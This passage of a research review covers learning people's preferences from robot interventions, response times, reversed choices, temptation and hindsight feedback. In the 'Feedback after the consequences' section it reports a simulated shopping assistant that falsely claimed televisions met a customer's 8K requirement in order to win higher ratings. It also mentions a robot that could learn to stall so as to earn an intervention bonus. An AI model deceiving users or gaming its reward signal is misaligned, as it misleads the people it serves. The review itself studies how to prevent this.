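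Each hypothesis produces pairs of moments, one better than the other, and a neural network learns values that fit them. In the table, these pairs are added to the earlier comparisons between the corrected path and the robot's plan. Goal error is again the distance between the inferred goal and the true one, and forecast error is how far off the system was in predicting when the person would step in.

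| Pairs used for training | Goal error | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| After: whole path against whole plan | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| After: moment by moment | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Before: steady decline | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Before: peak and drop | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

The person's actions after stepping in best predicted her goal, and steady decline best predicted when she would step in. A model that combined the two did about as well as the better one on each task, and beat an adapted version of MILE on both. It also worked about as well for people whose corrections it hadn't seen in training. Comparing only neighbouring moments gave more accurate estimates of her goal than comparing every earlier moment with every later one, which suggests that an intervention is better evidence about recent changes than about the whole path.

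These forecasts covered only attempts that ended in a correction, so the system had to predict when a person would step in, not whether she would. The results therefore don't show that it can recognise lasting approval. If behaviour does decline steadily before a correction, then for some of the time she is silent, the person is tolerating behaviour that is already getting worse.

### When silence is not approval

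A person may also stay silent because she isn't looking, which weakens the evidence from silence much more than the evidence from stepping in. Suppose that when she is watching, she steps in on 90% of bad paths and 5% of good ones, and that both kinds of path are equally common. If she is always watching, her silence raises the probability that a path is good from 50% to 90%. If she looks away half the time, silence raises it only to 64%. When she does step in, the probability that the path is bad is 95% in both cases, because she steps in only when she is watching.

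Delayed interventions cause a different problem. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes a robot that veers off its path and a supervisor who takes over just before it would hit a tree. The robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path, and EIL might label the first part of the swerve as good enough. In the paper's experiments, some people supervising simulated cars reacted too late, and others saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover.

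Their method asks the supervisor to rate how late each takeover was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash or a takeover too late to prevent one. It treats the rating as her tolerance at the time. If she took over at a tolerance of 3, the errors in the preceding stretch added up to more than 3. If she stayed silent during another stretch at a tolerance of 2, its errors added up to less than 2, so that stretch was better. But silence at a tolerance of 4 can't be compared with a takeover at 3, because the errors she ignored could also have added up to more than 3.

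On a simulated highway, cars trained with EIL crashed or left the road in every test run, compared with 85% of runs for HG-DAgger and 34% for the new method. Zhu and colleagues attribute EIL's failures to counting the absence of a takeover as approval when supervisors took over late. The assumption did less harm on a roundabout, where EIL failed less often than HG-DAgger (30% against 36%). The new method also depends on honest ratings from supervisors. When the researchers replaced those ratings with the tolerance they had asked supervisors to aim for, its failure rate on the highway rose from 34% to 58%.

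How far people let a robot go before correcting it also depends on the robot. Wang and colleagues found that, among arms that moved efficiently, people corrected a competent arm with 14% of its path left, on average, and a clumsy arm with less than 5% left. A system that labels the same number of steps before every takeover as bad would therefore mislabel steps for at least one of these arms.

It is harder to tell how often the robot was about to fail when people did not step in, because the published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports that people missed 11.3% of the clumsy robot's failures, and that failures made up only 4.1% of the placements they left alone. But this robot was going to fail 75 times in 100. Missing 11.3% of those failures would leave 8.5 uncorrected, along with about 24.5 successes, so failures would make up 26% of the placements left alone.

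The figures for both robots fit much better if the paper has swapped two measures, the share of failures that people missed and the share of placements left alone that were failures. People would then have missed 7.1% of the competent robot's failures and 4.1% of the clumsy one's, as one would expect if they trusted the competent robot too much. The paper concludes the opposite. Failures would also make up only 2.8% of the placements people left alone with the competent robot, compared with 11.3% with the clumsy one. Silence would then be better evidence of success for the competent robot, largely because that robot succeeded more often anyway. The published shares are 7.1% and 4.1%, which would make silence better evidence of success for the clumsy robot.

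### What training methods assume about the moments before a takeover

Robot developers now use interventions to improve vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were often worse than their demonstrations, so the researchers' method, Q-OIL, treats a correction as a promising direction to explore. It gives the robot a bonus for actions taken during an intervention, but keeps that bonus from raising the estimated value of earlier moments. Otherwise the robot could learn to get stuck, because a person would then step in and the robot would receive the bonus.

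Improved with Q-OIL, a vision-language-action model that controls two robot arms put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 attempts. A method that combined copying corrections with ordinary reinforcement learning never succeeded. *BEE* (2026), another system for such models, learns how consistent people's corrections are in each direction of movement. It keeps the robot close to the human's correction where people agree and gives it more freedom where their corrections vary.

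*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) starts from the observation that people tend to step in when a robot struggles to enter a bottleneck, such as lining up a part with a hole, and hand back control once the robot is through. According to Korkmaz and Bıyık, this method and a later one, Sirius, also train the robot to copy its own uninterrupted actions, weighted differently from human ones. This assumes that a person who doesn't step in approves of the robot's exact action, which is a stronger assumption than EIL's.

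| Method | What it assumes about the moments before a takeover |
|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Nothing; it ignores them |
| EIL | The last few were bad and the earlier ones good enough |
| RLIF, as Teegavarapu and colleagues describe it | They deserve a penalty |
| MILE | At each moment, the expected gain from stepping in was probably below the threshold |
| Zhu and colleagues | Errors built up to the person's tolerance, but some of the moments may have been fine |
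| Wang and Fitzgerald | Behaviour got steadily worse, or peaked and then got worse |
| Q-OIL | They earn no bonus; its simulated supervisors step in mostly when progress stalls |

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) shows the operator a preview of the robot's planned motion so that she can take over before a mistake happens. The robot keeps planning while she is in control, and the system pairs its plans, as rejected options, with what she did instead, as preferred ones. Because she can take over early, the moments before a takeover may contain no mistake, and labelling them as bad would be wrong. Not stepping in could also become better evidence, because an operator who has looked at the preview and let the robot continue has accepted a motion she saw.

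## What does a slow choice reveal?

Suppose one traveller takes two seconds to choose a harbour hotel over a station hotel, and another takes forty seconds to make the same choice. A system that records only choices would treat them alike. The slower traveller probably found the hotels closer in value, though she may also have read the descriptions more carefully or stopped to answer the phone.

### The drift-diffusion model

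Psychologists usually explain the link between preference and speed with the drift-diffusion model. For a choice between A and B, it works like this:

1. The person reads the options. This is part of her *non-decision time*, which also includes the time she needs to press a button.
2. She starts to weigh the options, with her evidence at zero. Positive evidence favours A and negative evidence favours B.
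3. The evidence changes at an average rate of v, the *drift*, which stands for how much more she values A than B. Noise pushes it up and down along the way.
4. She chooses A if the evidence reaches the threshold b first, and B if it reaches −b first. A more cautious person has a higher b.

When v is small, the evidence wanders between the thresholds for longer and is more likely to end at the wrong one. The exact formulas are:

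P(choosing A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2bv))

mean decision time = (b ÷ v) × tanh(bv)

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. If v is 0, the mean time is b². If we ignore the times, the model reduces to the standard logistic rule, as Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*. The logistic rule here is the Boltzmann rule with β equal to 2b, so a person in this model becomes more reliable by waiting for more evidence.

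The table uses b = 1. The size of the noise sets the unit of time, so one unit could be one second or ten.

| Drift v | Chance of choosing A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Doubling the drift from 2 to 4 hardly changes what the person chooses, but it halves the time she takes. To combine the two kinds of evidence, count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. The average of these signed choices is tanh(bv), so dividing it by the mean time leaves a simple result:

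average signed choice ÷ mean decision time = v ÷ b

At v = 2, for example, 0.96 ÷ 0.48 = 2. Her choices alone show mainly which option she prefers. Adding the time she takes to choose shows how strongly she prefers it, relative to her caution.

Decision times also help with the traveller who takes the direct flight 73% of the time. Her choices alone are consistent with a reward difference of 1 and β = 1, or a difference of 2 and β = 0.5. In the drift-diffusion model, her mean decision time would be 0.23 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. A system could therefore use her decision times to tell the two cases apart, as long as the noise and the drift per unit of reward are the same in both.

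A single response time is evidence of how strong a preference is. Suppose a traveller with b = 1 chooses the harbour hotel, and that weak (v = 0.5) and strong (v = 2) preferences for it were equally likely beforehand. Her choice alone lowers the probability of a weak preference from 50% to 43%. If she took 2 time units to choose, the probability rises to 90%. If she took 0.3, it falls to 28%. Even the fastest choice could not lower it below 18%, because noise sometimes carries a person with a weak preference to the threshold almost immediately. In this example, a slow choice can therefore be stronger evidence of a weak preference than any fast choice can be of a strong one.

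### Evidence from people

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, tested the link between speed and preference on data from 171 people. The participants chose between gambles and sure amounts, between money now and more money later, or between ways of dividing money with a stranger. In every dataset, they took longest when their other choices implied that they were nearly indifferent between the options. Slow choices were also less consistent with the rest of a person's choices, and people were more likely to reverse them when the same question came up again.

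Response times can show which option someone prefers even when her choices are hidden. Suppose she takes five seconds to choose between $25 today and $40 in two weeks. The experimenter then raises the later amount to $50, which makes the decision easier for a patient person and harder for an impatient one. If she now answers in four seconds, she is probably patient, and if she takes six, she is probably impatient. Two real response times would be too noisy for this, but Konovalov and Krajbich recovered people's preferences reasonably well from response times across many choices. They also mention work from 2018 in which John Clithero used the drift-diffusion model to improve predictions of people's food choices.

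The pattern depends on people answering as soon as they have decided. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (2018), a study of social decisions, found the pattern when people had no time limit and when they had to hurry. It was much weaker when they had to wait ten seconds before answering, probably because many had already made up their minds. An app that disables its buttons until the user has scrolled to the bottom would lose information in the same way.

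Wavering can also show in how the hand moves. Mouse-tracking experiments record the cursor's path as a person chooses between two options, and a path that bends toward the rejected option suggests that she was partly drawn to it. In *Using dynamic monitoring of choices to predict and understand risk preferences* (2020), Stillman, Krajbich and Ferguson tracked people's movements as they accepted or refused gambles. The directness of these paths predicted people's risk preferences better than their response times did. Paths are also less vulnerable to distraction, since a ringing phone can lengthen a pause but is unlikely to bend the cursor toward the other option. A path that reverses direction may instead reflect a change of mind after the choice had begun.

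### When people disagree

Developers who train language models usually pool comparisons from many anonymous people. Suppose three people compare reply X with reply Y, each with b = 1. One strongly prefers X (v = 4), and the other two mildly prefer Y (v = −1 each). The average drift is +0.67, so X is better on average. But if all three answer many times, they will choose Y 59% of the time. A single Boltzmann model fitted to the pooled choices will therefore rank Y above X, and collecting more choices will only increase the statistical confidence in that ranking.

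Dividing the average signed choice by the average time doesn't solve this. The result is −0.17 ÷ 0.59, or about −0.30, which still favours Y. The ratio works only for a single drift, and these averages combine three people with different drifts.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, instead weight each choice by its own response time before averaging:

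estimated average drift = average of (signed choice × weight for that time)

At b = 1, their formula gives a choice made in 0.25 time units a weight of 3.0. The weight falls to 1.0 at 0.5 time units, 0.16 at 1 and 0.004 at 2. They prove that a person's weighted choice, averaged over the noise, equals her drift, whatever that drift is. The three people therefore contribute 4, −1 and −1 on average, which gives the correct answer of +0.67. The method works even when answers are anonymous and each person answers only once.

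The weights depend on b, which the system has to estimate. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest responses. Over a very short time, noise moves the evidence much more than drift does, so the rarity of very fast responses depends mainly on the distance to the threshold.

The researchers tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller amount of money today and $10 later. They estimated each person's preferences from that person's own choices and averaged these estimates to get a target. They then removed the identities and tried to recover the target from a random sample of the pooled data. With 5,000 choices, the estimate that used response times had a similarity to the target of about 0.998, where 1 means that the two weigh money and delay in the same proportions. The estimate from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Response times improved the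 estimate consistently but only slightly, because choices alone already came very close. The method should matter more where a minority has much stronger preferences than everyone else.

A bigger concern is the assumption that everyone has the same threshold. Echenique and colleagues show that if thresholds differ, their estimate of b approaches the lowest one in the group. Suppose a few careless people have b = 1 and everyone else has b = 2. The system would use b = 1 for everyone and treat a careful person with a drift of 4 as if her drift were about 1.3. If the threshold varies with something the developer can observe, such as the type of task, estimating it separately for each group would help.

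The average also requires comparing how strongly different people feel. Echenique and colleagues see this as an advantage, because Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no voting rule based only on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. But someone may have a high drift because she weighs evidence quickly, not because she cares more. Treating drift as a measure of welfare would give quick thinkers more influence.

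Researchers can also use response times to detect misleading choices, without a full model of how people decide. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) consider someone whose valuation of each option varies randomly between occasions. They give a condition under which her choices reveal which option she values more on average, whatever form the randomness takes. Roughly, the option she chooses more often overall must also lead among the answers she gives within any shorter time. The pooled choices between X and Y fail this test because X leads among the fastest answers, so a researcher who checked the response times would know not to trust the overall 59% majority for Y.

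### Using response times in machine learning

Human response times are scarce in the data used to train language models. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard preference datasets do not record them. Most tests of machine-learning methods that use response times therefore rely on simulated ones, often generated by the same drift-diffusion model that the method assumes.

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study a system that chooses which questions to ask a person so that it can find her favourite option in a limited amount of her time. It drops the least promising options as it learns. An online shop faces a similar problem, because shoppers skip most of the products it recommends, and it is hard to tell from hundreds of skips which products a shopper dislikes slightly and which she dislikes a lot.

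Their analysis shows that decision times help most when the preference is strong. At b = 1, the information in a choice alone falls from 0.99 at v = 0.1 to 0.07 at v = 2. When the system also uses times, the mean decision time plays a similar role, and it falls only from 1.00 to 0.48 over the same range. The guarantee itself depends on the shortest mean time among all the questions asked. A system without times could concentrate on close comparisons, where choices are more informative, but people answer those slowly, which uses up the budget.

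Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, deal with a different difficulty. In large datasets each pair of options may appear only once, so the system has to predict the mean response time from other pairs, and errors in that prediction distort the result. Suppose b = 1 and the true drift is 2, which gives an average signed choice of 0.96 and a mean time of 0.48. If the system predicts a mean time of 0.6, the simple ratio gives a drift of only 1.6. Their method corrects this with a rough first estimate of the drift, which can come from choices alone:

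corrected drift = average of [signed choice − (observed time − predicted time) × rough drift] ÷ predicted time

With a rough drift of 1.8, the corrected value is 1.96. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in the rough drift and the predicted time, so it is small if either error is small.

Response times can also help a model adapt to a new person. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a model to infer someone's preferences from a few example choices, without retraining it for each person. They prove that a simplified version of the model cannot do this reliably from choices alone for people unlike those in its training data, even with unlimited examples. Choices compress strong preferences, as the table of drifts shows, and the simplified model cannot undo that compression for everyone. Adding response times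 solves the problem in theory, but the proof relies on averaging the answers of many people with exactly the same preferences.

These methods all rely on a formula that links time to strength of preference. *ResponseRank*, by Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), makes a weaker assumption. It uses only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by the same person. If an annotator takes two seconds over one pair and five over another, the method learns a larger difference in value for the first pair. It doesn't assume that two seconds means the same for her as for a colleague.

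| Method | Result with simulated times | Result with human times |
|---|---|---|
| Echenique and colleagues | The error kept shrinking with more data, while the choice-only error levelled off | Similarity to the target rose from about 0.994 to 0.998 |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | The system found the best option more often, using simulated people fitted to three human datasets | None |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Errors fell on artificial data and on real images with simulated judgements | None |
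| Sun and colleagues, using GPT-2 | Accuracy for unfamiliar kinds of people rose from 69% to 88% | Accuracy rose from 63% to 71% |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | The method matched a choice-only baseline with 61–83% of the data | No benefit |

The human data in the study by Sun and colleagues came from 42 people who chose between pairs of snacks, with a lottery deciding which snack in the chosen pair they got. The 71% figure required 16 example choices. With only four examples, adding decision times raised accuracy from 58% to 61%. In the simulations, adding decision times reduced accuracy for familiar kinds of people from 93% to 91%, so the benefit came from adapting to new kinds of people.

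The test by Kaufmann and colleagues is the most relevant to language models. They used MultiPref, a dataset of 227 crowdworkers' comparisons of chatbot replies that includes response times. Ranking the comparisons by response time did not improve the trained model. Ranking them by how much four annotators agreed raised its score on a separate benchmark by three percentage points, so the method can work when it has a good measure of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the response times were uninformative because they included the time workers spent rating the strength of each preference and giving reasons for it, as well as choosing.

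### Other reasons for a slow answer

Caution can make a strong preference look weak. Someone with a strong preference and high caution (v = 2, b = 2) takes 1.00 time units on average, the same as someone with a weak preference and lower caution (v = 0.1, b = 1). High stakes could have the same effect if they make people more careful. A traveller may spend an hour confirming a honeymoon hotel that she strongly prefers, then take a second to choose between two sandwiches she hardly cares about. Comparing a person's decision times only with each other would not solve this, because her caution varies with the decision.

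Non-decision time also distorts the estimate. Suppose someone with v = 2 and b = 1 needs 0.5 time units to read the options and press a button. Her mean response time rises from 0.48 to 0.98, so the simple ratio gives a drift of about 1 instead of 2. If the delay is the same for everyone, a system can estimate and subtract it. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that leaving the delay in made little difference in their simulations, probably because the system only had to find the best option, not measure how much better it was.

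Reading time usually varies between comparisons of chatbot replies because long replies take longer to read. A developer could compare only pairs of similar length. Echenique and colleagues suggest including features such as length in the model of drift, which would account for long replies being harder to compare. This might introduce a new error if people also like or dislike long replies, because the system would have to separate the effect of length on speed from its effect on preference.

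Distraction can add almost any amount of time to a decision. In the earlier example, a decision time of 2 units meant a 90% probability of a weak preference. If the traveller spent 1.5 of those units on the phone, her decision took only 0.5, and the correct probability is 36%. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that attention varies among crowdworkers, and suggest using eye-tracking to filter out unreliable times. A simpler precaution is to ignore the time whenever the person switches to another window.

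Fatigue is harder to correct for, because a tired annotator may weigh evidence more slowly, which would make her preferences look weak, or lower her threshold for deciding so she can finish sooner, which would make them look strong. A very slow choice also doesn't show that she values the two options equally, since she may have no ranking of them.

Someone who gives slowly may simply find the two options almost equally attractive. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (2015) found that selfish and generous choices were equally fast once the analysis took account of how strongly people preferred one option. Slow choices can therefore mislead people who study character, some of whom have taken fast generosity as a sign of instinct and slow generosity as a sign that people had to overcome selfishness.

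### How people interpret hesitation

People draw similar conclusions from each other's pauses. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a friend who immediately picks a film over a hike, but hesitates before picking the film over a museum. She has never compared the hike with the museum, yet most people would guess that she prefers the museum, because it came closer to being chosen.

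Gates and colleagues modelled how people infer someone's preferences from the speed of her choices. They used Bayesian updating to work backwards through the drift-diffusion model, from a choice and its response time to the strength of the preference. Participants in their experiments followed the model's main predictions. The participants inferred a stronger preference from a faster choice, used response times to predict choices between new pairs of options, and took account of whether the chooser was cautious or careless. A fast choice is better evidence of a strong preference when the chooser is cautious, because she would normally wait for more evidence.

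People infer someone's preferences much less accurately when they cannot see the choices. In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024), 46 observers watched recordings of 16 people dividing points between themselves and someone else. After 12 decisions by each person, the observers estimated how that person would ideally divide the points. Their estimates correlated at 0.41 with the true preferences when they saw only the response times, and at 0.84 when they saw only the choices.

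The response times contained more information than the observers used. A drift-diffusion model fitted to all of each person's response times, without the choices, produced preference estimates that correlated at 0.83 with those inferred from the choices. Yet observers who saw both choices and times did no better than those who saw only choices.

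## When someone reverses a choice, which choice counts?

A traveller who books the station hotel in the evening, then cancels it the next morning and books the harbour hotel, has made two conflicting choices. Under the Boltzmann rule with a fixed β, the second booking offsets the first, just as steps right offset steps left in the corridor. A system that started with a 50% probability that the traveller prefers each hotel therefore ends at 50% again.

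That is a reasonable conclusion if nothing changed overnight. The table gives five explanations for her switch and the evidence that would support each.

| Why she switched | Supporting evidence | Which booking counts |
|---|---|---|
| Late evidence: she tapped before taking in everything on the screen | She switches within seconds, having seen nothing new | The second |
| New information: she read that the station hotel is being rebuilt | A relevant fact reached her between the bookings | Both, each given what she knew |
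| Temptation: she meant to save money, but now the harbour is in front of her | She picks the station hotel whenever the stay is far off and the harbour hotel whenever it is close | Often the one she made at a distance, though people dispute this |
| Plain inconsistency: no particular reason | She switches back and forth when asked again | Neither alone; the hotels are probably close in value |
| Changed preference: she now cares more about views than about price | Her other choices change too, and stay changed | The second from now on |

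### Evidence that arrives after the choice

People sometimes act on a decision before they have finished processing what they saw. Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009), in *Changes of mind in decision-making*, had three people watch moving dots and push a handle toward a left or right target to report which way the dots were drifting. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved. On some trials the hand started toward one target and then curved to the other, even though the dots were gone.

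The brain needs some 300 to 400 milliseconds to turn an image into a decision and a movement, so the last images before the hand moved came too late to affect the first choice but could still reverse it. Resulaj and colleagues extended the drift-diffusion model to include this late evidence. In their version, evidence keeps accumulating after it reaches the first threshold, and the person switches if it reaches a second threshold on the opposite side before a deadline. The random fluctuations in the dots support this account, because on trials with a reversal, the final moments of the display tended to favour the direction the person switched to.

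Most of these reversals corrected an error, and all three people were more accurate at the end of the movement than at the start. The second choice is therefore the better evidence. Choosing a hotel has no right answer in the way that judging the dots does, so the result applies to preferences only by analogy, but it is a good reason to discount a tap that someone undoes a second later. Resulaj and colleagues say their mechanism can't explain changes of mind that depend on recalling something or applying new values.

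A later paper, *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, reports that patients redirected a mouse movement on about 10% of trials when they were under no time pressure and the evidence stayed on the screen. In another later study, *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) found that people reversed choices even when they had no further evidence to process. Most of those reversals followed a slow first response, which suggests a different mechanism, so a switch after a long hesitation may not be the same kind of correction.

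The lack of a reversal is harder to interpret. Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014), in *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, studied what happens when changing course takes more physical effort. If effort affects whether people switch, someone who carries on to the first target has not necessarily confirmed her choice. The same is true of a traveller who keeps a hotel booking because cancelling it would require a phone call.

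New information can take hours or days to arrive. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated a chatbot's answers and rated them again about 44 hours later. Some changed their ratings after running the code or trying the advice. Others had checked the answers against websites, other chatbots or other people, which left some of them unsure.

A single reward function can explain both choices in such cases. Suppose a quiet room is worth 3 to the traveller and a harbour view is worth 2. If she thinks the station hotel is 90% likely to be quiet, booking it is worth 2.7 to her, so she does. After reading about the building work, she lowers the probability to 20%. The booking is now worth only 0.6, so she switches to the hotel with the view. A system can learn from both bookings if it has access to what she read. Otherwise, it may infer that she has stopped caring about quiet.

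### Temptation

Someone can also reverse a choice because one of the options has come close. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model this with *hyperbolic discounting*:

value now = reward ÷ (1 + k × delay)

The number k sets how steeply delay reduces value. At k = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so a person takes $100 today. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 now and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 comes, she takes the $100. If every day of delay reduced value by the same percentage, her ranking would never change.

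Evans and colleagues contrast two people who discount in this way, Alice and Beth. Both want to eat at a vegetarian café, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. Alice is *naive*, which means she expects her future self to value things as she does now. Beth is *sophisticated* and correctly predicts that she would give in if she passed the shop.

In an illustrative version of the example, a doughnut is worth 6, the café is worth 10, and k is 1 per minute. The doughnut shop is six minutes away, and the café is eight minutes away by the short route or ten by a detour that avoids the shop.

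| Where she is | Doughnut | Café, short route | Café, detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 ÷ 7 = 0.86 | 10 ÷ 9 = 1.11 | 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91 |
| At the shop door | 6 | 10 ÷ 3 = 3.33 | |

Alice takes the short route because 1.11 is the highest value at the start, then goes into the shop. Beth knows that the short route will end in a doughnut, so she compares 0.86 for that route with 0.91 for the detour and takes the detour. A model without temptation would have to treat her two extra minutes as a mistake.

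An observer can use the same arithmetic to infer how much each woman values the café. If the doughnut is worth 6 and neither woman makes random errors, Alice's path implies that the café is worth between 7.7 and 18 to her. If it were worth less, she would not have set out for it, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the shop. Beth's detour implies a value between 9.4 and 18. Both women therefore value the café more than the doughnut, even though Alice ate a doughnut.

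The path alone doesn't establish this, because other explanations also fit. Someone on Beth's route might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Evans and colleagues had their system infer preferences, beliefs and discounting together, and compared its inferences with people's judgements. The 120 people who knew that the walker understood the map, and who had seen two earlier trips to the café, rated temptation as the best explanation of both paths. Other participants, who had neither piece of background, more often suggested a false belief or a simple preference.

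In a final test, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once, by the detour. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 27 of the participants (54%) agreed. That is too close to an even split to show that people recognise temptation in such a record, but it suggests that they weren't just counting visits, which would have favoured doughnuts by two to one.

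### When the same question gets different answers

Sometimes a person changes her answer even though nothing relevant has changed. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often this happens by asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled.

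| | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed, out of those recruited | 19 of 30 | 52 of 82 |
| Details that varied between patients | Years of life gained, child dependants, drinking, past crimes | Years of life gained, elderly dependants, waiting time, working hours after surgery, obesity |
| Appearances of each repeated question | Once per session | Twice per session |
| Answers that differed from the person's usual one, on easy questions | 0.5–1% | 0.4–1% |
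| The same, on questions meant to be controversial | 5–10% | 12–14% |

The abstract gives a rate of around 10–18% for controversial questions, somewhat higher than these detailed results. Even someone who departs from her usual answer 14% of the time will contradict herself about 24% of the time when asked the same question twice.

These departures seem to come mainly from close calls. In Study Two, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 11 to 14 seconds on average, while other answers took 9 to 10 seconds, as the drift-diffusion model predicts. People were also more consistent when their other answers implied a bigger gap in priority between the two patients. They rarely saw their answers as slips at the time, since they used a "go back" button on fewer than 2% of trials.

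The Boltzmann rule suits this kind of reversal well. A departure rate of 14% means that β times the reward difference is about 1.8, and the system can estimate this product from the whole set of answers without deciding which answer was real. A single answer is much less useful. The most informative answers are also the least stable, because hard questions show where a person draws the line. Boerstler and colleagues note that some participants may have been indifferent between the patients, so their varying answers could be consistent with a stable view.

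Some people may also have changed how they weighed the details. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of different people on about 74%. Models of a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule agreed on only 88% to 89%, because 60 answers are too few to learn the rule exactly. The fitting process therefore doesn't explain seven to nine percentage points of the disagreement between models of the same person.

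### What regret adds

*Felt regret* is a person's wish that they had chosen differently. It is distinct from the formal regret used to score clips. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of social media use, describes felt regret as a comparison between what someone got and what they could have had.

Regret can help distinguish temptation from a changed preference. If Alice gave in to temptation, she will probably regret the doughnut, but if she no longer likes vegetarian food, she probably won't. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely, and she would feel regret 70% of the time if she gave in to temptation and 20% of the time if her preference changed. If she does feel regret, the probability that she gave in to temptation rises from 50% to 78%.

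Luck makes regret weaker evidence. Suppose a flight connection works 95% of the time and saves a night in an airport hotel. One traveller in 20 will miss it and wish she had booked a later flight, even if the short connection was the best choice for all of them. Hindsight has a similar effect, because she now judges the booking using facts she didn't have when she made it. A bad mood can also make any recent choice look worse. The timing of a survey matters too. According to *Before You Scroll Again*, people regret actions more in the short term, while regret about inaction builds up over the years. A survey the morning after a decision would therefore miss much of the regret about trips not taken.

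It may also be unclear what the regret is about. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, counts regret as evidence that an AI led the user astray only if the user connects it to something they did because of the AI's guidance. A remark like "I'm so stupid" doesn't count by itself.

### Feedback after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve chatbot training by collecting feedback later. Developers usually ask for a rating at the end of a conversation, when the rating depends partly on what the person expects to happen next. A chatbot can therefore raise its rating by raising the person's expectations. In the paper's simulations, a shopping assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed.

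Before the rating, their method has a language model simulate what the customer buys and whether it meets her needs. The rater then judges the conversation knowing that outcome. The assistant can still mislead the customer, but doing so no longer raises its rating, because its sales talk doesn't affect the simulated product. This holds even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate.

Liang and colleagues used simulated raters for training, then tested the finished assistants on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement to meet, talked to one assistant and decided whether to buy. They rated the service on a five-point scale, and rated it again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

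| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Benefit of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Ratings given before the outcome were almost the same for a misleading assistant as for an honest one. This is strong evidence for waiting for the outcome, at least in a simple case. The researchers told participants what to want, and one fact settled whether they had got it. No single fact settles whether a holiday or a university course was what a person wanted, and her tastes may change before she can judge it.

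### Surveys about what people click on

Social media companies face a similar problem because they learn mostly from clicks and viewing time. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones in their feed. The tweets were the top ten chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed.

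Users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm is known to keep people on the site longer, so their behaviour and their stated wishes seem to conflict for political content. However, the effects are small, and the survey covered tweets the algorithm selected, whether or not the person had ever clicked on similar ones.

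In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 young adults who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers screened out people without such a gap, so the study helps explain the gap but can't show how common it is.

How someone came to content may be better evidence of her preferences than how long she stayed. In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), participants described recommended content as more regrettable than content they had searched for or subscribed to. *Before You Scroll Again* cites a study of 86,402 app sessions in which session length did not predict how meaningful or problematic a session felt, but whether the person had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit did.

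Some companies already combine clicks with surveys. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), several platforms found that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with whether users kept coming back, although the correlation depended on the survey's wording.

### Which self should decide?

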